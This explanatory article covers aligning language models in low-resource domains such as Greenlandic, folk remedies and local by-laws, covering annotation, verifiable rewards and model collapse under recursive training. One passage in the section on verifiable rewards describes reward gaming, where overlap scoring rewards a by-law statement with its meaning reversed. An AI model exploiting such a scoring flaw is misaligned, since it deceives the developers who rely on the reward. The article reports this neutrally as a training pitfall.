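# Aligning AI models where the truth is scarce and hard to check: minority languages, folk knowledge and local law

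## What it means to align a model when few people can check it

Alignment is the work of getting a model to behave as people intend. For a language model, a program that produces text in reply to text, much of that work consists of people marking some answers as better than others and developers adjusting the model to give more of the better kind. When a question has a correct answer, the marks are only as good as the marker's knowledge of it. The ground truth is that correct answer, together with whatever makes it correct.

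Developers can hire someone who knows the correct answer to most questions that people ask in English. Finding such a person is much harder when the question is about Greenlandic, which has about 57,000 speakers, a plant remedy that only a few old people in one district know how to prepare, or a by-law that applies to a single town. These topics belong to low-resource domains, which have little reliable text or data and few people who can judge an answer.

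A low-resource language can still be in wide use. In *Tokenization on Trial*, Ploeger, Saucedo and colleagues (2025) studied machine translation between Danish and Greenlandic (also called Kalaallisut), which they describe as a lively language that people of all ages use every day, including teenagers in their text messages. Yet OPUS, a public collection of translated texts, held only 291 matching samples for the pair, most of them a single word. The researchers graded their systems with automatic scores that measure how much a translation overlaps with an existing one. They write that human graders would probably have shown more, but native professional translators are scarce.

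### Where training needs somebody who knows

Training begins with pretraining. Developers collect a very large body of text, typically from web crawls, books and articles, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes, and train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nobody grades anything at this stage. The right answer is whatever token comes next in the text, so the model learns from false sentences just as it does from true ones. It learns about the world from the people who wrote the text, and the method relies on most of them having known what they were writing about.

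It also relies on repetition, which puts the tail of a distribution, meaning its rare words, forms, facts and views, at a disadvantage. Greenlandic has a very long tail because its verbs can take many suffixes. For example, *ilinniartilaartarpaannga* is one word for "they taught me a little, more than once". Learn Greenlandic's *Tutorial plans*, from an online course by Per Langgård, chief adviser at Greenland's Language Secretariat, gives beginners about 65 stems, seven or eight suffixes and 14 endings. These combine into more than 50,000 word forms. Most of them will be rare or missing in any collection of text, even though they are correct.

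After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on demonstrations, which pair a request with a good reply. Somebody has to write that reply, or at least recognise it as good.

Then comes reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps:

1. Human annotators rank several of the model's answers by some criterion, such as harmlessness.
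2. Where several annotators ranked the same answers, the designers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. The designers use the rankings to train a reward model, a second model that can score any answer.
4. They adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores.

Knowledge of the truth has to enter at step 1, because the later steps only extend it to new answers. Annotators who can't tell a correct Greenlandic word ending from a wrong but plausible one will still rank the answers, presumably by something they can judge, such as tone or apparent confidence. The reward model then applies that preference to answers no annotator saw.

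The other main method replaces the annotators with a check. A verifier is any person, program or model that accepts or rejects an output, and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards it is normally a program. *CPMobius* (2026), a paper on training models to reason without outside data, gives the usual rule: the reward is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states the full objective as a loss to minimise. With the signs reversed, the developers maximise

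$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{verify}(y, y^*)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big]$$

The first term is the average reward over the model's answers *y*. The second is a penalty, with weight *β*, that grows as the model in training (*π*<sub>θ</sub>) moves away from a reference version of itself (*π*<sub>ref</sub>). For low-resource domains the important symbol is *y*\*, the reference answer, which is a given in the formula but which somebody had to supply.

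When nobody has checked the answers, developers can draw many from the model and treat the most common one as correct, as *CPMobius* explains. This works as long as the most common answer is right, which is an optimistic assumption for a rare verb form. If eleven out of sixteen answers have the same wrong ending, all eleven earn the full reward.

### Why a proof is easier to check than a verb

Mathematics is the best case for checking a model's work when experts are scarce, because programs such as Lean and Isabelle can check a formal proof step by step against fixed rules. They need no reference answer, and a person who does not understand the proof can run the check and get the same result as an expert. People still have to make sure that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove.

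*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists other domains that programs can check: computer code, by running tests; games, by who won; and factual questions, by looking the answer up in a database. Database lookup is a much weaker check than the others, since it assumes that somebody competent has already compiled the database. Even with a database, the scoring can go wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from this kind of training, warns that a checkable reward can still be gamed. For example, scoring search answers by their overlap with a reference text can reward the wrong passage. If the reference were a by-law stating "Dogs must be on a lead in the park from May to September", this method might reward "Dogs need not be on a lead in the park from May to September", because the two share nearly all their words.

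*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, assigns verifiable rewards to tasks with an external check and human preferences to tasks that are subjective or depend on context. Questions about a verb form, a plant remedy or a by-law fit this division badly, because their answers do not depend on the annotator's taste but no program can check more than part of them.

Greenlandic verbs take many endings, but these are regular enough for software to handle. Learn Greenlandic's *Lecture II-3.1* lists eight verbal moods. In the indicative alone, a verb with an object has 28 endings, one for each usable pairing of six subjects with six objects. The *Word Generator*, a public tool from Oqaasileriffik, the Language Secretariat, builds the finished verb from a stem, mood, subject and object. A developer could use such a tool to reject malformed verbs, but it would not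 show whether a well-formed verb means what the writer intended, or whether any speaker would put it that way.

### What makes an answer correct, and who may decide

Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators. Under *extension*, they apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for. Under *evidence*, they know something the designers do not. Under *authority*, they are entitled to settle a question because of who they are, which Coyne ties to their being a random or representative sample of the public.

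Designers have commonly aligned models by extending their own judgement. The OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they used 75% agreement with themselves as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. This approach fails for Greenlandic verbs if the designers don't know the language, because they have no judgement to extend. They need evidence from people who do know it, and sometimes a ruling from people with the standing to give one.

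**Language.** Speakers' usage makes a form correct, but official writing has a second standard, maintained by a small body. Oqaasileriffik's *Language Council* describes a council that approves new Greenlandic words, forms and phrases and advises the authorities and the public. Greenland's government appoints the members, five for 2026–2029, on the recommendation of the university, the national library and associations of writers, media workers and others. The council has authority in roughly Coyne's sense, though by appointment rather than random draw. A fluent speaker outside the council can give excellent evidence of how people talk but cannot change the official spelling.

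Statements about plant remedies often combine claims that need different checks. The people who prepare a tea can say whether people in their district drink it for fever, but finding out whether it lowers a fever takes testing on patients. A checker also has to know which plant is meant, and that is often uncertain. In Papua New Guinea, most indigenous plant and animal names have no established translation or scientific identification, according to *Language and ethnobiological skills decline precipitously in Papua New Guinea*.

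Under European Union law, a company can register a traditional herbal product without clinical trials if people have used it for at least 30 years, including at least 15 in the EU, and the safety data are sufficient, according to *Herbal medicinal products*, a guide from the European Medicines Agency (EMA). EMA says elsewhere that the product's effect need only be "plausible on the basis of long-standing use and experience". National authorities decide whether to register it. So a model that correctly states that a remedy is registered may still be wrong to add that trials have shown it to work.

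An answer about a by-law is correct if it matches the law in force, which includes more than the by-law's text. By-laws are local laws for a specific area, as the British government explains in *Making, amending, and revoking countryside recreation byelaws*. In England a council makes them and, for most kinds, a government minister must confirm them. Under *Part XI General Provisions as to Local Authorities* of the Local Government Act 1972, a council may not use its general power to make a by-law for a purpose that other legislation already covers in that area. A by-law's validity can therefore depend on statutes it doesn't mention. If someone breaks a by-law, most councils can only prosecute in a magistrates' court, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Local Government Reorganisation 2026*. A council clerk or a solicitor can give good evidence of what the law is, but the court decides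 the case.

### Hard to find, never written down, or in dispute

The common complaint that "the data is lacking" in all these domains covers three different difficulties, and solving one can make another worse.

Sometimes the truth is on record but hard to find. The text of a by-law, for example, sits in a council's files or on its website, perhaps as a scan or beside an older version. A text that is easy to find may also be out of date. Councils in England copy their by-laws from templates, called model by-laws, issued by the ministry responsible for local government. When the ministry revised these, it removed those that national legislation had superseded but did not require councils to update their existing by-laws, Smulian reports in *Ministry issues revised model byelaws*. In Greenland the obstacle can be language. Officials often draft laws in Danish, and Ploeger and colleagues found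 that only some of the 2,545 documents in the public law collection had a Greenlandic translation. Better search and more translation would help, and one competent person with access to the files can usually settle a doubtful case.

Search doesn't help when people know the answer but nobody has written it down. In the Ethiopian district that *Ethnobotanical Study of Traditional Medicinal Plants* covers, people pass on remedies mostly by word of mouth, especially from parent to child. Elderly healers keep theirs secret because the remedies bring in income and because they believe a remedy loses its power once others know it. A model cannot learn what nobody has written down, and an outsider cannot easily check what the model invents instead. Unwritten knowledge is also slow to collect. In *Yapay zeka çağında küçük diller dijital dünyanın dışında kalıyor*, an August 2026 report by the Turkish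 news agency Anadolu Ajansı, the linguist Nicholas Evans says that five years of fieldwork in Papua New Guinea produced about 35,000 words of analysed text. If collection is left too late, there may be nobody left to ask. *Nine Centuries, Seven Words*, a study of minority villages in southern Italy, found that people first stop gathering a plant, then forget how to prepare it, and remember its name longest. A word list from such a village can therefore suggest plant knowledge that people there no longer have.

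Even competent people disagree about what is correct. The official Greenlandic verb ending for "we" acting on "them" is *-vavut*. According to Learn Greenlandic, people today almost always use *-vagut*, which the language board insists is incorrect in writing. The suffix *-sima-* causes more heated arguments. Its basic meaning is a lasting result, so *iserpunga* means "I come in" and *isersimavunga* means "I am indoors". But *-sima-* has been turning into a sort of past tense, partly through translation to and from Danish, which must mark the past tense where Greenlandic need not. Some readers might now take *isersimavunga* to mean "I came in". More text would show how many people write each form, but it will not settle the dispute, which is over whether that number should count.

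Designers who confuse questions of fact with questions about what a community thinks will handle disagreement among annotators wrongly. Coyne argues that on a question of fact, they can reasonably treat a split as noise and take the majority answer. If three of five annotators misremember a by-law, though, the majority is wrong and somebody should check the text. When designers want to know what a community thinks, the split is the finding, and a majority vote erases it. For example, if three of five Greenlandic speakers prefer *-vagut*, the other two have made no mistake, and a model that has learned only the majority form misses real variation in the language.

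### From one model to the next

Errors of all these kinds can outlast the model that made them. Suppose an office in Greenland uses a model to translate a notice from Danish, and the model wrongly uses *-sima-* as a plain past tense throughout. The office puts the notice on its website, a web crawler copies the page, and a developer includes it as ordinary Greenlandic text in the training data for a new model. That data contains the error slightly more often than the old model's data did, so the new model makes it slightly more often, in text that other people then publish. Training data produced by a model, including machine translation, is synthetic data, whether or not anyone labelled it as such. A generation is one round of this cycle, in which developers train a model and its output helps to train the next. Over many generations, the models may lose quality or variety, which researchers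 call model collapse. An unsupported claim may also come to look well sourced because later texts cite it or one another, which is citation laundering. A Greenlandic speaker who notices the odd tense can get the office to correct its notice, but this doesn't correct the copies already in the training data.

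## How errors build up from one generation to the next

When the Greenlandic office published its notice, one model's mistake entered the training data of the next. To work out what happens over ten or a hundred such steps, researchers usually simplify the cycle. A developer trains a model on a corpus (a body of text), has it generate a new corpus of the same size, and trains the next model on the new corpus alone. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, call this a worst case that is unlikely in practice, and keeping human text in every round prevents much of the damage. But a few lines of arithmetic solve the simple version and show why corpus size matters so much.

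### Three sources of error

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons why a model departs from its training data.

Statistical approximation error comes from finite samples. A developer never has all the Greenlandic that people might write, so by chance any sample will contain too much of some forms and miss others entirely. The error shrinks as the sample grows.

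Functional expressivity error comes from a model's limited capacity to represent the data. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. If half the healers in a district use five grams of a plant and the other half use 15, the fitted curve peaks at ten grams, a dose nobody uses, and more data would not fix this. On its own, this error doesn't grow after the first model, because the second model can copy the first model's curve exactly.

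Functional approximation error comes from imperfect training. The training procedure may favour some solutions over others, or its objective may reward something slightly different from copying the data faithfully. The model then fits the data less well than its capacity allows.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) still uses the same three categories. Shumailov and colleagues call finite samples the primary source of error. The effect of finite samples is also the easiest to calculate, because it can be done without knowing the details of the model's design.

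### How a range of answers narrows

Suppose healers in a district put different amounts of a dried plant in a cup of tea, and the amounts follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance *σ*², which measures how widely they spread around their mean. A simple model learns the curve from *n* recorded amounts by calculating their mean and variance. It then generates *n* new amounts, from which the next model learns.

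The standard maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is the average squared distance of the amounts from their own mean. It comes out slightly too small on average, because the amounts in a sample lie closer to the sample's mean than to the true one. The expected shortfall is a factor of (1 − 1/*n*), and it applies again in every generation. After *k* generations, the expected variance is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_k^2] = \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma_0^2$$

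With 100 recorded amounts, about 37% of the original variance is left after 100 generations. With 10,000, about 99% is left.

Statisticians can remove the shortfall by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*, which gives an unbiased estimate. The expected variance then stays the same from one generation to the next, but Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance itself still falls to zero with probability 1.

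Most chains lose variance because each generation multiplies it by a random factor. Suppose the factor were either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal odds. Its average is 1, but one rise and one fall together leave 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original variance. Over many generations, a few chains reach very large variances and keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. With 100 amounts per generation, the median chain has about 36% of its variance left after 100 generations if the unbiased estimate is used, and about 13% if the maximum-likelihood estimate is used, for which the average is 37%.

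The mean also drifts, because each generation estimates it with a small random error that later generations don't correct. As the variance shrinks, these errors get smaller and the mean settles on a value. The last model in the chain therefore always gives the same dose, which may not be the dose that was typical in the district.

*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the number of generations before the variance collapses grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, and concludes that collapse could be very slow for models trained on very large datasets. This is reassuring for English, but much less so for a folk remedy that only a dozen people have described.

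### How a rare form disappears

Words are simpler than doses, because a word is either in the sample or not. If speakers use a form once in every 1,000 words, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 words misses it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

A model that learns frequencies by counting gives a probability of zero to any form missing from its training corpus. It never generates that form, so the next corpus doesn't contain it either, and the form cannot return. A form that makes up 1 in 1,000 words has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being missing from a sample of 10,000 words.

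A form that gets through the first round is still at risk, since its count goes up or down by chance each time. Suresh and colleagues derived a formula for how long a word lasts. It gives these approximate chances that a form is still present, if every generation's corpus is the same size:

| Occurrences in the original corpus | After 1 generation | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
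| 1 | 63% | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | over 99% | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | over 99% | over 99% | 86% |

Whether a form survives depends on how many times it occurs in the corpus, and so on the size of the corpus as well as how common the form is. A form that speakers use once in 10,000 words occurs about 100,000 times in a billion words of text. In the 35,000 words that Nicholas Evans collected in Papua New Guinea, it would occur three or four times, which gives it slightly less than an even chance of lasting ten generations. Small corpora therefore lose their rare forms sooner than large ones.

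Summary statistics can easily miss the loss of rare forms. Seddik and colleagues measure diversity using the sum of the squared probabilities of all the words. One minus that sum is the chance that two words drawn at random are different. In their model, this chance is multiplied by (1 − 1/*n*) each generation, where *n* is the number of words in the corpus. In a corpus of 35,000 words, about 99.97% of this diversity would remain after ten generations, even though many of the rarest forms had gone. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of the tail early model collapse. In late model collapse, the model's output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

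Even a large corpus can contain very few examples of a particular fact. Seddik and colleagues model a program that predicts the next token from the preceding ones, and their *n* is the number of examples of one particular context. An English corpus may contain billions of words but only five sentences that state the fine for letting a dog off its lead in a certain town. With five examples of a context, 11% of the diversity in the next token remains after ten generations, compared with 99% with 1,000 examples.

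If the chain runs long enough, only one continuation remains, which Seddik and colleagues call total collapse. They prove that each continuation's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability. If one Greenlandic writer in ten used the official ending *-vavut* and the rest used *-vagut*, about one chain in ten would end with only *-vavut* and about nine in ten with only *-vagut*.

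Real language models do more than count words, so the rule that a missing form cannot return is too strict for them. A model that has learned Greenlandic stems and endings separately might rebuild a regular verb form that its training data lacks, but it could not rebuild a plant's name this way. The same ability can also produce forms that no speaker has ever used.

### Errors that all point the same way

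The losses described so far are random. Population geneticists call this process drift when it changes how common a gene is. Drift favours no particular form, so two developers who ran separate chains from the same text would lose different forms. If each chain had a 37% chance of losing a form in its first round, the chance that both lost it would be about 14%, and the developers could recover many of the lost forms by pooling their text.

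Bias pushes every chain in the same direction, so pooling does not remove it, and a larger sample may not either. One common source is how developers generate text, often with a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even likelier, or top-p sampling, which keeps only the likeliest tokens up to a chosen total probability. Xie and Hu point out that these settings remove rare events from the generated text before the next model trains on it. With top-p at 0.95, a word ending that falls in the least likely 5% for its context never appears there, even in a billion generated words.

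In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) represent this practice by multiplying the variance of a bell curve by a number *λ* between 0 and 1 before drawing from it. This soon reduces the variance far more than drift does. If *λ* is 0.9, the expected variance falls to about 35% of its original value after ten generations and to less than 0.003% after 100, however large the sample. With 10,000 samples per generation, drift alone would leave 99% after 100 generations.

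Bias can also come from what a model has learned elsewhere. One example is the wrong use of *-sima-* as a plain past tense. Almost every story and report in English or Danish marks the past tense, and a model trained on a great deal of either language may carry that pattern into Greenlandic. If it does, so will every later model with the same background.

### When learners share the same expectations

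Psychologists studied this kind of bias before language models existed. In iterated learning, one person learns a language from another's sentences, then produces sentences for a third person to learn from, and so on. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) works out where such a chain ends if every learner follows the rules of probability.

Each learner starts with a prior, written *P*(*h*), which gives the probability of each possible language *h* before any data arrive. After seeing some sentences *d*, the learner updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule:

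$$P(h \mid d) = \frac{P(d \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The learner then picks a language at random according to the updated probabilities and uses it to produce sentences for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish prove that, after enough learners, the probability that a learner speaks a given language equals that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain began with.

Suppose the chain has already reached the prior, so that a learner speaks language *h* with probability *P*(*h*) and the sentences *d* occur with probability *P*(*d*). The chance that the next learner picks *h* is the sum, over all possible sentences, of *P*(*h* | *d*)*P*(*d*). By Bayes' rule, each term equals *P*(*d* | *h*)*P*(*h*). Because the probabilities *P*(*d* | *h*) add up to 1, the sum is *P*(*h*), so the distribution stays at the prior. Standard results on chains of this type show that the process also reaches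 the prior from any starting point, as long as it can move between all the languages and does not fall into a fixed cycle.

Griffiths and Kalish also give an intuitive explanation. The original data influence only the first learner directly, whereas the prior influences every learner.

They illustrate the mathematics with a choice between two languages, and the case of *-sima-* can be worked through in the same way. Suppose that learners give an 80% prior probability to the past-tense reading and 20% to the older reading, a lasting result. Each learner sees one example, which points to the previous learner's usage 95% of the time. If the chain starts with a speaker of the older usage, the chance that a learner has adopted the past-tense reading is 21% after one generation, 63% after five and 76% after ten, and it levels off at 80%. Giving each learner three examples instead of one slows the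 change, so the chance after ten generations is only 26%, but it still levels off at 80%.

This suggests that if a model trained mostly on English were repeatedly trained on its own Greenlandic output, its Greenlandic would drift towards whatever its English training makes it treat as likely. Griffiths and Kalish explicitly include data from other domains in the "prior", so habits acquired from English text count. The less Greenlandic each generation has to learn from, the faster this drift should be. The drift does no harm where English habits happen to suit Greenlandic, but elsewhere the original human text has less and less influence on the result.

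The theorem does not prove this will happen, because real models may break its assumptions. It assumes that all learners share one prior, but developers change their models' design and training data between generations. It also assumes that learners choose a language at random, in proportion to how probable they think it is. If they always choose the most probable language instead, the result depends on how much data they see as well as on the prior. In the one-example case above, such learners would always follow the example, and the two readings would end up equally common despite the 80% prior. If the prior were above 95%, they would adopt the past-tense reading at once, whatever the example. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) proposes a way to test whether a language model's decisions are random or deterministic in this sense.

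*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies the theory to language models and describes the link as a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. That caution seems right, because the theory gives good reason to expect English habits to build up, but experiments are needed to measure how fast they do so in any real model.

### The first experiments

Two groups released the best-known early experiments as preprints in 2023 and published them formally in 2024.

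Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block with 64 more, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process for nine generations, running each experiment five times.

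They scored the models by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained without any of the original data, performance worsened by "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", in the paper's words. When the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance worsened only slightly.

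More of the generated text consisted of sequences that were highly probable under the original model, but some of it was text that the original model would never have produced. In the paper's best-known example, the researchers gave the models a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued with muddled but recognisable sentences about architecture. By the ninth generation, the output was a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Text generators often repeat themselves in this way, so the researchers also tried penalising repetition, which doubled the perplexity.

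This experiment shows that the cycle can damage a real language model, but it does not separate drift from bias. The researchers generated text with beam search, a method that looks for highly probable continuations, so the generated data already favoured common text. The test was also milder than it might have been, because the prompts came from the original human text and the researchers used real validation text to choose the best model as the base for later generations. A developer working on a language with almost no reliable text may not be able to select models this way.

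Alemohammad and colleagues trained image models, starting each generation from scratch. They used 70,000 photographs of faces for one type of model and 60,000 handwritten digits for another. They compared training on synthetic images alone with adding either the same real images or new ones in each generation. Reusing the same real images merely delayed the decline, while adding enough new ones prevented it.

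The researchers measured quality as the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and diversity as the share of real images that fall within the range of what the model generates. When they trained only on synthetic images, sampled without favouring likely ones, both scores fell clearly within five generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern on the generated faces, possibly a product of the model's design, grew stronger with each generation. Generated digits were illegible by the tenth generation.

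When the researchers favoured likely images, the digits stayed legible, but diversity fell even faster. By the tenth generation, the model was producing close copies of a single set of ten digits, and its diversity score was zero. Anyone who checked those digits one at a time would have found nothing wrong. A Greenlandic speaker who checks a model's sentences one at a time could miss the same kind of loss, since every sentence may be correct while the model uses fewer and fewer of the language's forms.

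## Why keeping human data helps, and why it helps small domains least

In the experiments where models degraded within a few generations, the researchers had mostly discarded the human data after the first round. In practice, earlier human data generally stays on the web when a new model comes out. A by-law that a council put online in 2015 is still there after ten generations of machine-written summaries, and a developer can train on both. The main reply to fears of collapse starts from this fact. Researchers distinguish between a "replace" regime, in which each generation's synthetic data displaces the earlier data, and an "accumulate" regime, in which it is added to the earlier data.

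### What changes when the old data stay

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the regimes in linear regression, a setting simple enough to solve exactly. The model predicts a number as a weighted sum of *d* features. It might predict the strength of a tea from the amount of leaf, the heat of the water and the steeping time. It learns the weights from *T* human examples, each of which includes random noise with variance *σ*². It then generates *T* new examples with fresh noise. The next model learns from these alone (replace) or from everything so far (accumulate). After *n* generations, the average squared error of the predictions is

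$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The fraction in both formulas is the first model's error. Under replacement, each generation adds that same amount of error. Under accumulation, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the pool when it arrives, so its noise moves the weights a tenth as far and adds a hundredth as much squared error. These additions shrink fast enough that the total error never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error.

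| Generations | Replace | Replace, with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

The numbers are multiples of the first model's error. In the third column, the developer still discards the old data but generates as much new data as the accumulated pool holds. The error grows slowly but without limit, so dataset size alone does not explain the benefit of accumulation.

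Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a nine-million-parameter model on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "original" data were synthetic. The first model had a test loss of 1.82, where lower is better. By the fourth generation the loss was 2.39 under replacement and 1.74 under accumulation. Some of the improvement under accumulation may come from extra training, because each model made one pass over a dataset that kept growing. When the researchers generated text at a low temperature, the fourth-generation loss was 5.82 under replacement and 1.75 under accumulation.

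When the researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces, the models lost some rare features even with accumulation. Later models kept the main kinds of variation, such as gender, but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

The ceiling is also a multiple of the first model's error, which is large when human examples are few. With ten features and a noise variance of 1, the first model's error is about 0.01 with 1,000 human examples and about 1.11 with 20. Even after 100 generations of replacement, the 1,000-example chain has an error of 1.01, which is below the 20-example chain's starting error. Accumulation keeps the 20-example chain's error below 1.83 but can't bring it under 1.11.

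Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, derived a similar result for the bell curve, which applies to the healers who put different amounts of a plant in their tea. If every generation adds *n* amounts to the pool, the expected variance settles at

$$\sigma_0^2\;\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

If the original records are kept, 100 recorded amounts retain about 98% of their original variance however long the chain runs, compared with 37% after 100 generations of replacement. A dozen amounts retain about 87%, compared with almost none under replacement. But most of the 13% loss happens in the first generation, when a model learns from too few healers to cover the full range, and keeping the records doesn't prevent that loss.

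### When nobody can train on everything

Accumulation assumes that each developer trains on the whole pool, so each new model takes more computing power to train. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a middle case, in which all the data stay in the pool but each model trains on a random sample of fixed size. Across five settings, from fitting bell curves to pretraining small language models, the error was between those of the other two regimes and usually levelled off.

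Keeping the human text preserves rare forms better than replacing it does, because a form that one sample misses is still in the pool and can appear in a later one. But the chance of drawing it falls as model-generated text accumulates. Suppose each generation adds as much text as the original human corpus contained. After nine additions, human text is a tenth of the pool. If a Greenlandic form occurs three times in the human text, a new sample the size of the original corpus has only a 27% chance of including any of those three examples. If it misses all three, the next model can learn the form only if earlier models learned it and used it correctly.

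The evidence for the levelling-off comes mostly from experiments. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that even full accumulation avoids collapse only under regularity conditions, which are technical assumptions about the data and the models.

### The amount of human data and its share

A small domain can have too little human data, too much synthetic data, or both. To find out which matters more, Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on HelpSteer2, a collection of instructions and replies. They had it write new replies, kept about 55,000 that were short enough, and trained models on many mixtures of human and synthetic data. Alone, the number of human examples explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and the human share of the data explained 34%. Both matter, since each improved the prediction when added to the other.

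Adding about 1,024 synthetic examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 human examples or fewer, but when there were more human examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised it.

The experiment had an advantage that small domains lack. The model that wrote the synthetic replies had learned from HelpSteer2, apparently from all 12,000 or so examples. A mixture of 128 human and 1,024 synthetic examples therefore drew indirectly on thousands of human examples that were not in the mixture. If only a dozen people have described a remedy, a model writing synthetic descriptions of it cannot have learned from thousands of good human ones.

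Whether synthetic data help can depend on the quality of the model that writes them. In *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), researchers trained language models on synthetic text first and human text afterwards. High-quality synthetic text improved the result, but low-quality synthetic text left the models worse than if they had seen only the human text, even after the later training on human text.

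### Why more data can stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2025) used similar mathematics in *Strong Model Collapse* but reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They found that larger datasets can stop helping even if only one training example in 1,000 is synthetic. Their 2024 preprint of the same title put the figure at one in 100.

They also use linear regression, but their synthetic examples come from a source with the wrong weights. The number *c*² measures how far that source's answers are from the truth, on average. If a share *p* of the *n* training examples is synthetic, and there are many more examples than features, the error is approximately

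$$E \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

More data shrink the first term but not the second. With ten features, a noise variance of 1 and very poor synthetic data (*c*² = 1), their full formula gives these errors:

| Training examples | No synthetic data | 1% synthetic | 10% synthetic | 50% synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.010 | 0.25 |
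| 10,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 0.25 |

Making 1% of the training data synthetic has almost no effect on a model trained on 1,000 examples, but beyond 100,000 examples it stops nearly all further improvement. A 1% share is therefore a bigger concern for English than for Greenlandic. The danger for a small domain is a large share of poor synthetic data, which does serious harm at any dataset size.

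The result assumes that the dataset grows without limit while the synthetic share stays fixed, and that the synthetic source keeps making the same errors however many examples it produces. It also assumes that the developer simply mixes the two kinds of data, and that the model is linear or a simplified neural network.

It is also compatible with the upper limit on error that Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved. In their setting, 1,000 human examples and 99 synthetic batches of 1,000 give an error of about 0.016. If all 100,000 examples were human, the error would be 0.0001. The error stays bounded, but the 99,000 synthetic examples do not reduce it.

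Experiments on language models have shown a milder effect so far. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on children's stories, moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from more data. They expected a plateau at larger sizes but did not reach one. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports on more than 1,000 models, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. Good mixtures contained about 30% synthetic text when it was rephrased from existing documents. This makes sense if rephrasing mostly preserves what a person wrote, which keeps *c*² low. A model that writes about a town's by-laws from memory has no source document to work from.

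Dohmatob and colleagues also examined a possible remedy, in which the developer trains a model on the mixture, uses it to correct the synthetic examples, and trains again, repeating this several times. Larger datasets then help again, but only if human data grow at least as fast as synthetic data and the developer can tell the two apart. If human data are a vanishing share of the total, each repetition makes the error worse.

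### Eight meanings of collapse

Some of this disagreement arises because researchers define model collapse differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. Three concern average error on real data, and require that it rise catastrophically, rise at all, or grow without limit. Four concern the model's output: its variety shrinks towards zero, distinct groups vanish or blur together, rare material disappears, or the model produces material unlike anything in the original data. The eighth is that additional data help less than they should.

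Researchers can therefore look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. In one experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of an image model doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted it as collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising. Speakers of a minority language might not accept the second description if a model's error in their language had doubled.

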